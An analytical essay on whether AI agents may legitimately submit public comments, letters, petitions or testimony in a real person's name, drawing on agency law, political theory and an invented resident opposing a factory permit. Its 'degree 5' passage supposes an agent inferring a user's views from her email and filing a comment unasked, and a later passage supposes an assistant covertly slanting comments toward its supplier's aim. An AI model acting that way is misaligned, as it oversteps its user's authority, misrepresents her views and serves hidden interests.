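# When an AI agent may legitimately speak for a real person in civic processes

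## Comments, petitions and letters, and what AI agents do in them

Between elections, governments hear from the public in several ways. Regulators publish draft rules for comment, legislators' offices receive letters from voters, parliaments count signatures on petitions, and committees listen to witnesses. A submission usually carries somebody's name, and officials have generally taken the name to mean that a real person holds the view and chose to express it.

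AI has loosened that link. Early chatbots wrote text that a person then had to copy into a form. An AI agent can take actions as well as write, so it can fill in the form or send the email itself. A regulator can now receive a comment under the name of someone who agreed to it but wrote none of it, never opened the form and may not have read it. When is such a submission legitimate, and what must the person's agreement consist of?

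### Four ways to be heard

Much of the American debate concerns comments on proposed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules, an agency publishes its proposal, takes comments for a set period and must consider them before it issues the final version. Lawyers call this process notice and comment, and the public file of comments is called the docket. Almost anyone may take part, because the act requires only that the commenter be a "person", according to Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months. The agency must respond to every significant comment, and significance depends on content, so one letter with a fact that the agency lacked can count for more than a hundred thousand that only object. The act does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* by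 Marcum and Paine (2026), who both once read and answered comments for the federal government.

Commenters in these dockets often don't have to give their names. GAO (2019), the audit office of the US Congress, noted that agencies need not collect or verify commenters' identities. According to *How We Handle Your Comments*, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service accepts anonymous comments, publishes the first and last name of anyone who supplies them, and does not check that the details are accurate. Once a comment is posted on Regulations.gov, the federal website for comments, neither the commenter nor the agency's staff can edit it.

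Permits follow a similar procedure on a local scale. A large industrial source of air pollution needs an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act, usually from a state or local air agency. The federal regulation, in the eCFR's *Permit issuance, renewal, reopenings, and revisions*, requires the agency to allow at least 30 days for comments on a draft permit, offer a hearing, answer all significant comments in writing, and keep a public record of who commented. Commenters need no special standing. For example, the Valley Air District's *Title V Operating Permits*, from a regulator in California, invites "any interested member of the public". Someone unhappy with the outcome can often petition the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to object to the permit, as EPA's *Participate in the Permitting Process* explains. In July 2026 EPA proposed letting states decide whether to take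 any comments on construction permits for smaller sources, known as minor sources, though the proposal would not change Title V. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, opposed the change in *EPN Comments on Minor New Source Review Program* (2026).

A letter to an elected official does not go into a docket. Anyone can write one, though legislators' offices tend to give priority to people who live in the district and often ask for a postal address. American law generally does not require the official to answer the letter or even read it. The office normally does not publish it, although public-records laws cover some officials' mail. A letter's influence is political. Staff commonly sort letters by issue and position and count them, so the number of letters matters in a way that the number of comments is not supposed to in rulemaking.

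A petition collects many people's names under one text to show how many support it. On the UK Parliament's petitions website, British citizens and UK residents may sign. The government responds to a petition at 10,000 signatures, Parliament considers a debate at 100,000, and the site does not publish the names of ordinary signers. American advocacy groups also file petitions as comments, typically as a list of signers attached to a single submission, and the Fish and Wildlife Service counts each signer separately. Such totals deserve some caution, because the form on Regulations.gov used to ask anyone who attached a file how many people it represented. It accepted any answer up to 999,999 and added it to the public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on one docket whose total went from 310 to more than a million by the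 next day. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question in September 2026.

Testimony is a spoken or written statement to a body that is holding a hearing. Committees of the US Congress mostly hear invited witnesses, while many state legislatures and city councils let any member of the public sign up to speak or file a statement. The witness's name normally goes on the public record, and the committee does not have to reply. A witness who speaks can also be questioned, unlike someone who sends a letter or comment. Permit hearings carry a stronger duty than most, because the air agency must answer significant points whether people raise them aloud or in writing.

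### Writing, sending and agreeing

In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. Here the principal is the real person whose name is on the submission, and the agent is software. Authorization is the principal's agreement to a submission, or to a kind of submission, in their name.

Arguments about AI in public comment often fail to distinguish who wrote the text, who sent it and who agreed to it. These can be three different parties, and often were before AI. With a form letter, an organiser at an advocacy group writes the text and many people send it under their own names. A lawyer may file a client's comment, but the comment is still the client's. The Fish and Wildlife Service publishes a "Submitter's Representative" for such cases, meaning the person who entered the comment if that was somebody other than the submitter.

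Software can now do both the writing and the sending. Resistbot, an American service that reports a total of more than 54 million letters, invites users on its home page, *Write to Your Elected Officials in Minutes*, to paste in a news article or a bill number. The service then drafts a letter about it and delivers the letter to the user's representatives by email, fax or post. A user who doesn't know what to say can instead sign a campaign, agreeing to a text that another member wrote and Resistbot sends.

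The named person's agreement separates all of these from fraud. When the Federal Communications Commission took comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, millions of comments were filed under the names of people who did not exist or had not sent them. Those comments were falsely attributed, and they would have been no better if a person had typed each one. Even with software that could reliably detect AI-written text, an agency would still not know whether the person named on a comment had agreed to it. Brookings similarly said it was unclear what an agency could do with the results of detection tools, because a person could have submitted the comment regardless of what drafted it.

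### Five degrees of delegation

People can hand over a little of this work or nearly all of it. The scale below runs from an AI system that tidies a person's prose to one that speaks up without being asked.

| Degree | Who writes | Who sends | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI edits | The person, with corrections by AI | The person | The finished text |
| 2. AI drafts | AI, at the person's request | The person, after reading the draft | The finished text |
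| 3. One approval | AI | AI | This one submission |
| 4. Standing instruction | AI | AI | A kind of future submission, with the text unseen |
| 5. Unasked | AI, from a view that it has inferred | AI | Nothing about this submission |

Carol Brandt, an invented resident, drives a school bus and lives four streets from a glass factory whose Title V permit is up for renewal. The state air agency's draft permit would have an employee check the stack for visible smoke once a week, in daylight. Brandt leaves for work before dawn and often sees a dark plume over the plant at 4:30. She wants the agency to require monitoring that works at night, and she has 30 days to ask for it.

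At degree 1, she writes an angry 300-word comment. A chatbot fixes the spelling and suggests cutting a paragraph about the mayor, as a neighbour could have done. She then pastes the result into the agency's web form.

At degree 2, she types one sentence asking the chatbot for a comment against the daylight check because of what she sees on her way to work. The chatbot returns a page and a half that cites federal monitoring rules she has never heard of. She reads it, deletes a claim that her children have asthma because she has no children, and sends the rest. Most of the argument came from the software, but she has reviewed and signed it.

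At degree 3 she tells her agent to deal with the permit. The agent drafts a comment and asks, through a prompt on her phone, whether it may email the comment to the air agency. She taps "Allow". She could have read the comment first, but the agency cannot tell whether she did. The line between degrees 2 and 3 is less sharp than the table suggests, since people can also press "Send" on a draft they have barely skimmed.

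Degree 4 begins in January, when Brandt tells her agent to comment for her on any air permit within five miles of her house and to ask for stricter monitoring. The federal regulation requires air agencies to notify a mailing list that anyone interested can join, so the agent joins it, receives the notice about the glass factory in June and files a comment that Brandt has not seen. Her authorization is a standing instruction, given once for submissions that did not yet exist. It plainly covers the subject but does not mention the plume at half past four, which is the one thing she knows that the air agency may not.

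At degree 5, Brandt has never mentioned permits to her agent, but it has access to her email. There it finds a complaint to her sister about soot on the windowsills and a receipt for an air purifier. It infers that she would want tougher terms for the factory and files a comment in her name. The guess may be right, and she may approve of the comment when she finds out. In law, approval after the fact is called ratification. But she may also have kept quiet on purpose, for example because her brother-in-law works the night shift at the factory.

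### What consumer agents can do

Consumers can already buy most of this. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots, personal agents that work inside ChatGPT, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then they had required a $100 plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on a user's behalf, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta and a startup called Instinct sell rival assistants. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users tell the agent what they want done, link it to the relevant apps and decide which steps it may take without them. This setup resembles Brandt's instruction in January.

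Settings partly determine how often the agent has to ask. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that shows a proposed action and lets the user choose "Allow once", which corresponds to degree 3. Some users of personal accounts also see "Always allow", which lets supported actions go ahead without further prompts and so makes degree 4 practical. OpenAI lists sending an email or a comment among the actions that may need additional review, so "Always allow" will not always be available. These settings concern what the software may do with an account. Someone who chose "Always allow" so that the agent could reply to the dentist has not obviously agreed to take a public position on a glass factory. How far the permission extends to such a statement depends on what counts as authorization.

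The recipient may see no sign of any of this. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes how its reviewer had ChatGPT draft a message and prepare it for sending through the reviewer's own connected inbox. A comment from Brandt sent this way would look like any other email from her. That could change for at least some messages. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Mail from such an address would make it easier to see who sent it, but wouldn't show whether Brandt had agreed.

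Degree 5 is only slightly further from what companies advertise. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The software takes the initiative, but the user still makes the decision. An agent that spotted the draft permit and offered to write to the air agency would follow the same pattern. It would still be at degree 3, and would reach degree 5 only if someone removed the need for the user's approval.

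OpenAI's company policy, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, bars using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It defines campaigning in terms of messaging at scale about candidates, parties and ballot measures, so one resident's comment on a permit doesn't qualify. "Lobbying" is less precise, and a strict reader could extend it to a letter asking a legislator to vote a certain way.

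### Three positions

People who agree on the facts of Brandt's story can still disagree about which of her five comments the air agency should treat as hers. Some hold that a comment is hers if she agreed to it, regardless of who wrote it or what sent it. Others hold that people must speak for themselves, because a civic submission is worth hearing only if a person has formed the view and made the effort to express it. Still others think the answer depends on how the recipient uses the submission. On this view, an air agency looking for facts about a smokestack can ask less of Brandt than a legislator who counts letters to learn what voters want.

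## The case that a person's consent is enough

People have long spoken to their governments in words written by others. Farmers who could not write put a cross under petitions that scribes had composed. Lawyers draft their clients' filings, aides write senators' speeches, and trade associations answer official consultations for members who may never see the answer. Most people still attribute the filing to the client and the speech to the senator. On the view that consent is enough, the words became theirs when they adopted them. Carol Brandt's comment on the glass factory becomes hers in the same way, whether a cousin, a lawyer or a chatbot wrote it.

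### Author and actor

Hobbes supplied terms for this idea in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). The "actor" speaks or acts for somebody else, and the "author" owns what the actor says and does, much as a person owns goods. Authority is the right to do an act, which the actor holds by "commission or license" from the person whose right it is. A client who sits silent through a hearing is still the author, and the barrister who thought up every word of the plea is only the actor.

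Hobbes argued that an agreement a representative makes with authority binds the person represented as if they had made it themselves, but only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". Anyone who deals with a representative without knowing the extent of that commission takes a risk, and can ask to see it. If the authority is feigned, only the representative is bound. Hobbes applied the same reasoning to groups, arguing that a crowd becomes one person when a representative speaks for it with the consent of each member individually. A member who gave a limited commission is not responsible for anything done beyond it.

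On this account, Brandt is the author of any comment she commissioned, and the millions of net neutrality comments filed under stolen or invented names had no author in Hobbes's sense. His scheme fits software badly in one respect, because it assumes that actors are people, even though it allows them to represent things that cannot authorize a representative, such as a hospital or a bridge. A person who feigns authority can be held to the bargain, but when an AI agent files a comment nobody asked for, there is no such person, and modern law has had to deal with that differently.

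### From an instruction to authority

American lawyers usually look for the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that judges have made case by case. Courts rely on it heavily, though it is not a statute. For instance, a federal appeals court applied it as the federal common law of agency in a dispute over unwanted text-message advertising, according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*.

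The rules are easiest to see with a human helper, so suppose Brandt gives the job to a cousin. An agency relationship arises when she shows that she wants him to act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees. He then has actual authority for any act if, when he does it, he reasonably believes from what she has conveyed to him that she wants him to do it. Guessing her opinions, even correctly, is not enough. If he overheard her complaining to her sister about soot and wrote to the air agency in her name, he would have no authority, because she had not conveyed to him that she wanted him to write. Acting on such a guess is degree 5 on the scale of delegation, which the consent position rejects.

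No instruction spells out everything, so actual authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably believe the principal meant. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a boss who tells an assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, says it is urgent and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the matter was urgent and the boss said nothing about price. By the same test, a cousin whom Brandt told in January to ask for stricter monitoring on nearby air permits could choose which federal rules to cite and could probably request a public hearing, but could not ask the agency to shut the factory.

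Brandt can also revoke the agent's authority at any time by telling him, whatever they agreed earlier. It ends without her saying anything if circumstances change so much that he ought to realise she would no longer want him to act, as they might if she took a job at the factory in April. The agent therefore has to keep checking whether a standing instruction still holds.

Outsiders cannot see what passed between Brandt and her cousin, so courts protect them by also recognising apparent authority. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did. The agent's own assurances do not count. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, the Duke University law professor who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, illustrates the limits of the rule with a case about railcars. Albert Arillotta emailed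 a railway company offering to buy old railcars for scrap, collected them, and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express, a firm that shared its offices with Arillotta and had given him an email address on its domain. The court dismissed the claim. The judge reasoned that an email address shows some connection with a firm but not authority to buy railcars, because otherwise a night watchman could bind the company as well as its president could.

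Apparent authority hardly arises when Brandt's software writes from her own inbox, because the air agency would think Brandt was the sender. The railcar case suggests that if her assistant wrote from its own address, the address alone would not establish its authority.

Ratification gives an unauthorized act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that this consent must be more specific than the general consent that covers an agent's everyday dealings. The principal must know all the material facts and approve the particular act. In one Colorado case, a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by taking this money,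 but the court would not infer that without looking further into the facts. Likewise, if Brandt tells a neighbour she is glad someone finally complained about the plume, she has not ratified a comment she hasn't read.

DeMott also describes a problem of fairness. A principal who can ratify later has something like a free option, because she can see how things turn out before deciding whether to adopt the act as her own. She can watch the market before ratifying a contract, and could wait to see whether the neighbours are pleased or furious before ratifying a comment. A defender of consent who accepts ratification therefore has reason to want it promptly, and the conditions of valid consent have to account for any delay.

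Finally, an agent owes the principal loyalty. In everything connected with the job, the cousin must act for Brandt's benefit, not his own or anyone else's. This duty matters most when the instructions are brief, because it governs the choices they don't cover.

### Software as an instrument

None of this applies directly to an AI agent, because the law does not treat it as an agent. A legal agent has to be a person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties, and a program can do neither. DeMott describes a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

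In one respect this makes the user more responsible than the employer of a human being. An employer can escape liability when an employee goes on what lawyers call a frolic, such as taking the delivery van to the beach and hitting someone on the way. Software cannot go on a frolic, and if it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences under agency law are the same as for any other faulty machine. The user is therefore the person missing from Hobbes's account.

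State legislatures wrote a similar rule into commercial law long before chatbots. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official commentary, people supply the human intention by programming the machine and putting it to use. A company whose computer orders stock when supplies run low has therefore intended each order, even though nobody there thought about it.

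The drafters considered that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if it did.

Section 9 of the act helps Brandt more than section 14, which concerns contracts, because a public comment is not a contract. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and under the commentary, what a person's electronic agent does counts as that person's act. The statute covers "governmental affairs" as well as business, so a state air agency that accepts comments by email could reasonably attribute to Brandt an email that her software sent. However, the act does not establish how much weight the agency should give the email, and it applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically.

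The tool rule also covers too much. It would make Brandt responsible for the degree 5 comment, which her software sent without being asked, just as it makes a car's owner responsible when the handbrake fails and the car knocks down a fence. The owner must pay for the fence but did not decide to knock it down, and Brandt can likewise be answerable for the comment without having made it. In a sensible version of the consent position, the tool rule determines who answers for a submission, and the rules on authority determine whether the person has spoken.

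Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, borrow from agency law in much this way. They don't think it can apply directly to software, which can't consent to a relationship or be deterred by a lawsuit. Instead, they use it to specify the harms that engineers should design systems to avoid. An article in Communications of the ACM goes further and argues for treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, on the grounds that this would protect both users and the people who deal with them. Brandt might then be able to disown a comment that exceeded her instructions, whereas under the tool rule it would still count as hers.

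### Appearing through someone else

Federal agencies already deal with people through representatives. Section 555(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act (U.S. Code, *Ancillary matters*) entitles a party to an agency proceeding to appear in person or through a lawyer or "other duly qualified representative". Anyone an agency compels to appear may bring a lawyer or, if the agency permits, another qualified representative. Other interested people may also appear, so far as the orderly conduct of the agency's business allows. The section neither grants nor denies non-lawyers a right to represent others. In *Nonlawyer Assistance and Representation* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, describes the section's language as general. In practice, each agency decides much of this for itself.

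This supports the consent position in principle, because Congress did not require people to speak to their government in person. But it gives software no right to appear, and it does not govern Brandt's state air agency. The word "qualified" is also a problem for the view that consent is enough, since an agency may reasonably want to know something about the representative as well as whether the client agreed. That concern is greatest at hearings, where a representative argues and answers questions. Someone needs no qualifications just to post a comment for a neighbour.

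### Who gets heard

The practical case for delegation is that some participants already delegate everything. The company that owns the glass factory can act only through people, so it cannot write a letter itself. It can pay lawyers to watch for draft permits and consultants to model the smoke, and no shareholder needs to read what they file. A rule that participants must speak for themselves would burden only individuals like Brandt, who would have to do all her own watching and writing.

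Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how uneven the present system is. A recent revision of the federal limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and ended in a 200-page explanation. Agencies facing that volume give priority to comments from sophisticated parties who may sue. Ordinary people often don't know about a proposed rule, and those who do may not understand how it would affect them.

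A person may also lack the time, the English or the health to take part. Brandt drives a bus and would be writing on a phone. Another resident may know far more about the plume but speak only Vietnamese, or be too ill to sit at a keyboard for an hour. A relative or a legal aid office could help them, if one is available within the 30 days. An AI system costs little, is available at any hour, and can turn a few spoken sentences in one language into a comment in another.

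Resistbot lets people write to officials with very little effort. A user can start by texting the word "resist" to a five-digit number, and one message can reach a mayor, a governor and both senators. The home page advertises "No Research, No Writing Required". In its sample exchange, the user sends an article criticising a ten-year plan for the Postal Service, and the bot returns a letter raising "significant concerns" about the plan. The user never states an opinion. The software takes one from the article, and it becomes the user's only if they approve the letter. Someone who had sent the article because they disagreed with it would need to read the draft carefully.

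Resistbot reports more than ten million users. Its page also quotes an organiser of the campaign to repeal section 50-a, a New York law that kept police disciplinary records secret. Nearly 146,000 people emailed their state legislators in that campaign, and the organiser thought far fewer would have done so without Resistbot. These figures show that many people will send a message to a legislator when someone else does most of the work. They don't show how many of these people would otherwise have stayed silent, and the company chose to publish the organiser's testimonial.

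Caputo proposes a three-layer system meant to produce useful comments rather than just more letters. First, the agency would publish an AI-generated explanation of its proposal alongside the official text, with a chatbot that answers questions about a person's own situation and cites the documents behind each answer. The second layer would help people write comments by asking how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have, which alternative they would prefer and what they would trade for it. It would then put their answers into terms the agency has to address, though people could still write freely if they preferred. Finally, software on the agency's side would group the comments by issue, so that staff could answer each issue and show how they had dealt with it.

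The middle layer would have helped Brandt. If asked about her evidence, she would have mentioned half past four in the morning, which her January instruction left out. The system could also tell people that they have no relevant objection, which a service that exists to send letters has less reason to do. Caputo acknowledges that fixed questions might force unusual concerns into preset categories.

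The gains may not go to people like Brandt, because wealthy participants will buy better models and spend more on running them. Caputo answers that wealthy participants already have expert help, so the same tool may add more for someone who has none. That is a plausible prediction. The access argument is strongest for help with understanding and writing, where the person still answers questions and approves the result. It also supports standing instructions, for the narrower reason that an agent that watches for notices can help people who would never have learned that a proceeding was open.

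### A delegate for every citizen

Taken to its limit, the consent position leads to something like the proposal in *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), which would give every citizen an AI delegate trained to reflect their political views, ethical intuitions and preferences about public spending. The delegates would read each bill and vote on it, making direct democracy possible in a large country where not everyone has time to study legislation. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their delegates and could step in on any question they cared about. Lavi compares the arrangement to hiring a lawyer, who represents a client's interests while knowing more about the subject than the client does.

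Lavi makes the proposal conditional on solving the problems of error and bias in language models. Populism is one of three other worries that would remain even with perfect software. People who give opinions without bearing responsibility for the result may choose carelessly, and manipulators could target the delegates directly. To address this, Lavi proposes separate procedures for laws of different importance, much as constitutions are harder to change than statutes.

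Another worry is privacy, since each delegate would hold a detailed record of its owner's politics. Lavi replies that people now care less about political anonymity, and that they may not need it once power is widely shared. This is unconvincing because a secret ballot protects voters from employers and husbands as well as from dictators, and sharing political power widely would not stop a husband from demanding to see the delegate's settings.

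Lavi considers power the most serious obstacle, because only very powerful leaders could introduce such a system, and they would then have to give that power away. Lavi calls the model speculative, even "paradoxical", but defends working on it as a kind of Pascal's wager, because a model that nobody develops will certainly never be used.

Someone can accept that an agent may submit comments for a person without accepting that it may vote on laws for them. A comment gives officials something to consider, while a vote on a bill helps to decide it. The Restatement allows that some acts cannot be delegated, so an agent's performance of them does not count. Some votes can be delegated, since shareholders routinely vote by proxy and British electors can appoint a proxy for a general election. But these are specific exceptions with their own rules, and they do not establish that consent alone would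 be enough to hand over a citizen's vote on every law.

### Costs to people who never agreed

Rules made for commercial transactions may be a poor guide to civic processes. If Brandt's software orders forty filters for her air purifier instead of four, she gets the bill, so she has a reason to monitor the software. The shop, for its part, chose to sell to customers who use such software. The electronic transactions act was written on the assumption that there were "two willing parties" like these. A careless comment costs Brandt nothing, but staff at the air agency have to answer any significant point in it, the factory may have to pay for new equipment, and the neighbours will breathe the factory's emissions. The comment also stays on Regulations.gov as it was posted, whereas Brandt could return the extra filters.

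Defenders of consent can reply that Brandt's comment would affect all these people even if she had written it herself. The purpose of commenting on a permit is to affect others. And a comment, unlike a contract, binds nobody. The air agency makes the decision, must have reasons for it, and can ignore a bad argument. The factory can submit its own evidence that the plume is harmless steam. It is protected by how the agency weighs the evidence, which does not depend on whether Brandt wrote the comment herself.

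This reply seems right for comments that contain evidence or arguments. It works less well for letters to a legislator, which staff often just count. Nobody tests the reasoning in a tally, so a thoughtless letter keeps its effect. The reply also leaves the problem of volume unsolved. Writing a comment used to take an evening, which kept numbers down without a formal limit. If every household in the county had a standing instruction like Brandt's, each draft permit could bring thousands of competent, slightly different comments, and staff would have to check all of them for new points.

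Better software for agencies would reduce that burden. Under Caputo's proposal, duplicate comments would count as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence. An advocate of consent can accept this, but must then concede that Brandt's agreement makes the comment hers and gets it into the file without entitling it to any particular weight.

### Agents that serve someone else

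Suppose a clean-air group offers free AI assistants to everyone within five miles of a factory. Brandt installs one and tells it to comment on air permits for her. She wants the air monitored at night. The group wants the factory to close, and has set up the assistant to stress whatever makes closure more likely. The assistant's comment asks for night monitoring, but also describes the factory's plume as proof that the owners cannot be trusted with a permit. Brandt agreed to have a comment sent, but the assistant wrote it partly to serve the group's aim of closing the factory.

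A human agent in that position would breach their duty. Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses every material fact that would reasonably affect her judgement. She must also consent to a specific act, or to a type of act she could expect in the ordinary course of the work. A sentence in the terms of service about "partner organisations" would hardly meet that standard. But the assistant is a tool and owes Brandt no such duty. Desai and Riedl find that the standard theory of software agents in computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they argue that developers should include it in the training of such systems.

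Defenders usually argue that people have always joined associations with agendas. A member of a gun owners' club or a trade union knows roughly what it will say and lends it their name for that reason. The same holds for software if the supplier is open about who it is and what it wants. There is also no neutral supplier. Caputo points out that an air agency running its own commenting tool could play down the costs of its proposal. The suggested safeguards are a legal duty to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and an independent body that checks samples of the tool's output.

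Disclosure works reasonably well when people see the text. On Resistbot, a campaign's organiser gains followers as the campaign spreads, and so benefits from each signature whether or not the wording suits the signer. But the signer can read the letter and decline. A standing instruction removes that chance. Brandt might know that a clean-air group built her assistant and still never find out that the assistant had called for the factory to lose its permit. She could protect herself by asking to approve each comment before it is sent, which would move her back to degree 3.

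## The case that people must speak for themselves

Approving each comment would protect Brandt from statements she disagrees with, but she would still only be accepting or rejecting someone else's thoughts. Some people think this defeats the purpose of asking her. Even if she consented and the comment is accurate, they can object that she missed the chance to work out her own view, that citizens must address their government personally, or that officials can't learn much about how strongly she cares from a tap on a phone. These objections rule out different things, so they need separate treatment.

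### What people learn by taking part

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked what people would be like under a perfectly good despot who managed everything well. He expected them to be passive, because few people take the trouble to think about public questions when their thoughts will have no effect. Citizens who sat on a jury or held a parish office, by contrast, had to weigh interests other than their own. Mill judged a government both by how well it handled public business and by its effect on its citizens' minds.

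An AI agent could resemble the good despot by getting Brandt a sensible permit without involving her. If she writes the comment herself, she has to decide whether she wants monitoring at night or wants the factory gone. She may realise that the money for a camera on the stack would come from the same budget as her brother-in-law's wages, and she may end up asking for less than she first intended. If software turns her irritation straight into a legal argument, nothing prompts her to think about any of this.

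Carole Pateman developed the idea in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), which drew on Rousseau and the socialist G. D. H. Cole as well as Mill. She argued that the main function of participation is educational. People learn to take part by taking part, and they gain confidence that they can affect decisions. Pateman was mostly interested in workplaces. She did not count it as participation when managers consult staff only to win acceptance for a decision they have already made, and she called it partial participation when staff can influence a decision that managers still control. Brandt's comment is partial participation at best, since the air agency decides. Pateman's theory therefore supports putting residents on a local air board more strongly than it supports making them write their own comments.

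Field experiments also support this case. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, testimony to the US Congress, summarises nineteen years of experiments with online meetings in which constituents discuss an issue with their representative. He reports lasting gains in political knowledge, trust and voting rates. Previously disengaged people prepared for the meetings and contributed more than those who already called their representative's office, and 94% described the meetings as very valuable for democracy. Neblo designs these meetings, so he is not a neutral judge. They are also conversations, in which people hear other views and get answers, so his results don't show that anyone learns much by sending an email and receiving an automatic acknowledgement.

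Without an agent, most people would probably not write to their member of Congress at all, so they lose no practice in citizenship by delegating the letter. In Neblo's 2025 survey of 1,001 American adults, about 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year, and he thinks the true figure is closer to one in seven.

Mill's argument is also about what is good for Brandt. An air agency that wants to know about smoke has no obvious reason to discard a true observation because the person who supplied it learned nothing by doing so. The argument supports building procedures that make people think. It also gives Brandt a reason to be wary of standing instructions, because if she settles her position in January and the agent acts on it for years, she may never have to think about air pollution again.

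### Acts that nobody can do for someone else

American voters cannot send a proxy to vote in a public election. A voter who cannot see or read the ballot may bring a helper, but under federal law the helper cannot be the voter's employer or union representative. A lawyer can write every word of a client's sworn statement but cannot swear to it on the client's behalf. States generally require voters to personally sign the petitions that put a proposed law or candidate on the ballot, with exceptions for people who physically can't.

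People must vote, swear an oath or sign a petition themselves, but they don't have to write the words. Election officials design the ballot, the law usually prescribes the oath, and the campaign behind the measure drafts the petition. A comment on a permit is nearly the opposite, because the air agency needs to know what the comment contains and has little reason to care who pressed "Send".

The law requires a personal act for somewhat different reasons when people vote, sign petitions and swear oaths. Votes and petition signatures go into a total that has legal force. Nobody examines the voter's reasons, so officials can only check that the right person acted, once and freely. An oath exposes the person who swears it to prosecution for lying. In all three cases, officials rely on the fact that a particular person acted, whatever the words say. Britain's exception for proxy voters fits this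 account, because the law limits how many people one proxy may vote for, and a single AI company acting for a million voters would far exceed that limit.

By this test, most of Brandt's comment is not a personal act. Her demand for night monitoring is only as strong as the reasons for it, which anyone could have supplied. An exception is her statement that she has seen a dark plume at half past four. Software can phrase it, but if the factory disputes it, the agency needs a witness who will stand by it. Testimony at a hearing is even closer to an oath, because officials can question her.

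A letter to a legislator is a harder case. Staff count letters much as clerks count signatures, but no number of letters obliges the legislator to do anything. A letter can also begin a conversation, which might need a person at both ends. In *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe, an elected representative, describes constituents who answer every reply with another polished essay of several thousand words. A chatbot can write one in thirty seconds, but the legislator may spend hours checking its claims. Eventually the legislator realises that the constituent is only passing messages to and from a language model. McCabe doesn't object to people using AI for research or to tighten a draft, but wants "your actual thoughts, in your own words".

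That seems a fair condition for a conversation. A representative who wants to persuade Brandt, or to find out what would satisfy her, accomplishes nothing by persuading her software. But many letters ask only for a vote on a bill. It would be odd to require Brandt to write such a letter herself when the office will only log it as for or against.

### Effort as evidence

That mark is still useful to the legislator if people make it only when they care. Legislators have long treated the effort of writing a letter as a strong sign that an issue matters to the sender, as the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Economists call this a costly signal. According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge each other's written messages, a signal seems costly if it is hard to fake, possible to verify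 and a sacrifice for the sender. A handwritten apology is therefore more convincing than a text message with the same words.

In a hypothetical district, a legislator has 100,000 constituents, of whom 2,000 care intensely about a bill. If a letter takes half an hour to write, half of those 2,000 write, along with 0.1% of the others. If software reduces the work to one tap, 60% of the 2,000 write, along with 5% of the others.

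| | Half an hour per letter | One tap per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the 2,000 who care intensely | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Letters from the other 98,000 | 98 | 4,900 |
| All letters | 1,098 | 6,100 |
| Share from people who care intensely | 91% | 20% |

The legislator now hears from 200 more of the people who care most, but can't pick them out. Each letter is still some evidence that its sender cares intensely, because someone who taps is about ten times as likely to care that much as a constituent chosen at random, of whom only 2% do. The total also shows that at least 6,100 people were willing to put their names to the position, which the old system would not have revealed.

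The legislator can no longer judge how strongly people feel from the number of letters. Suppose the number who care intensely doubles to 4,000. The count nearly doubles too, to 2,096, under the half-hour system, but rises by less than a fifth, to 7,200, under the one-tap system. A catchier notification that persuaded 6% of the indifferent to tap, rather than 5%, would produce almost the same rise. An official who knew both response rates exactly could calculate how many cared, but nobody has those figures. Standing instructions make the problem worse because the person does not even tap, so a letter that arrives in June shows only that the sender cared enough to change a setting in January.

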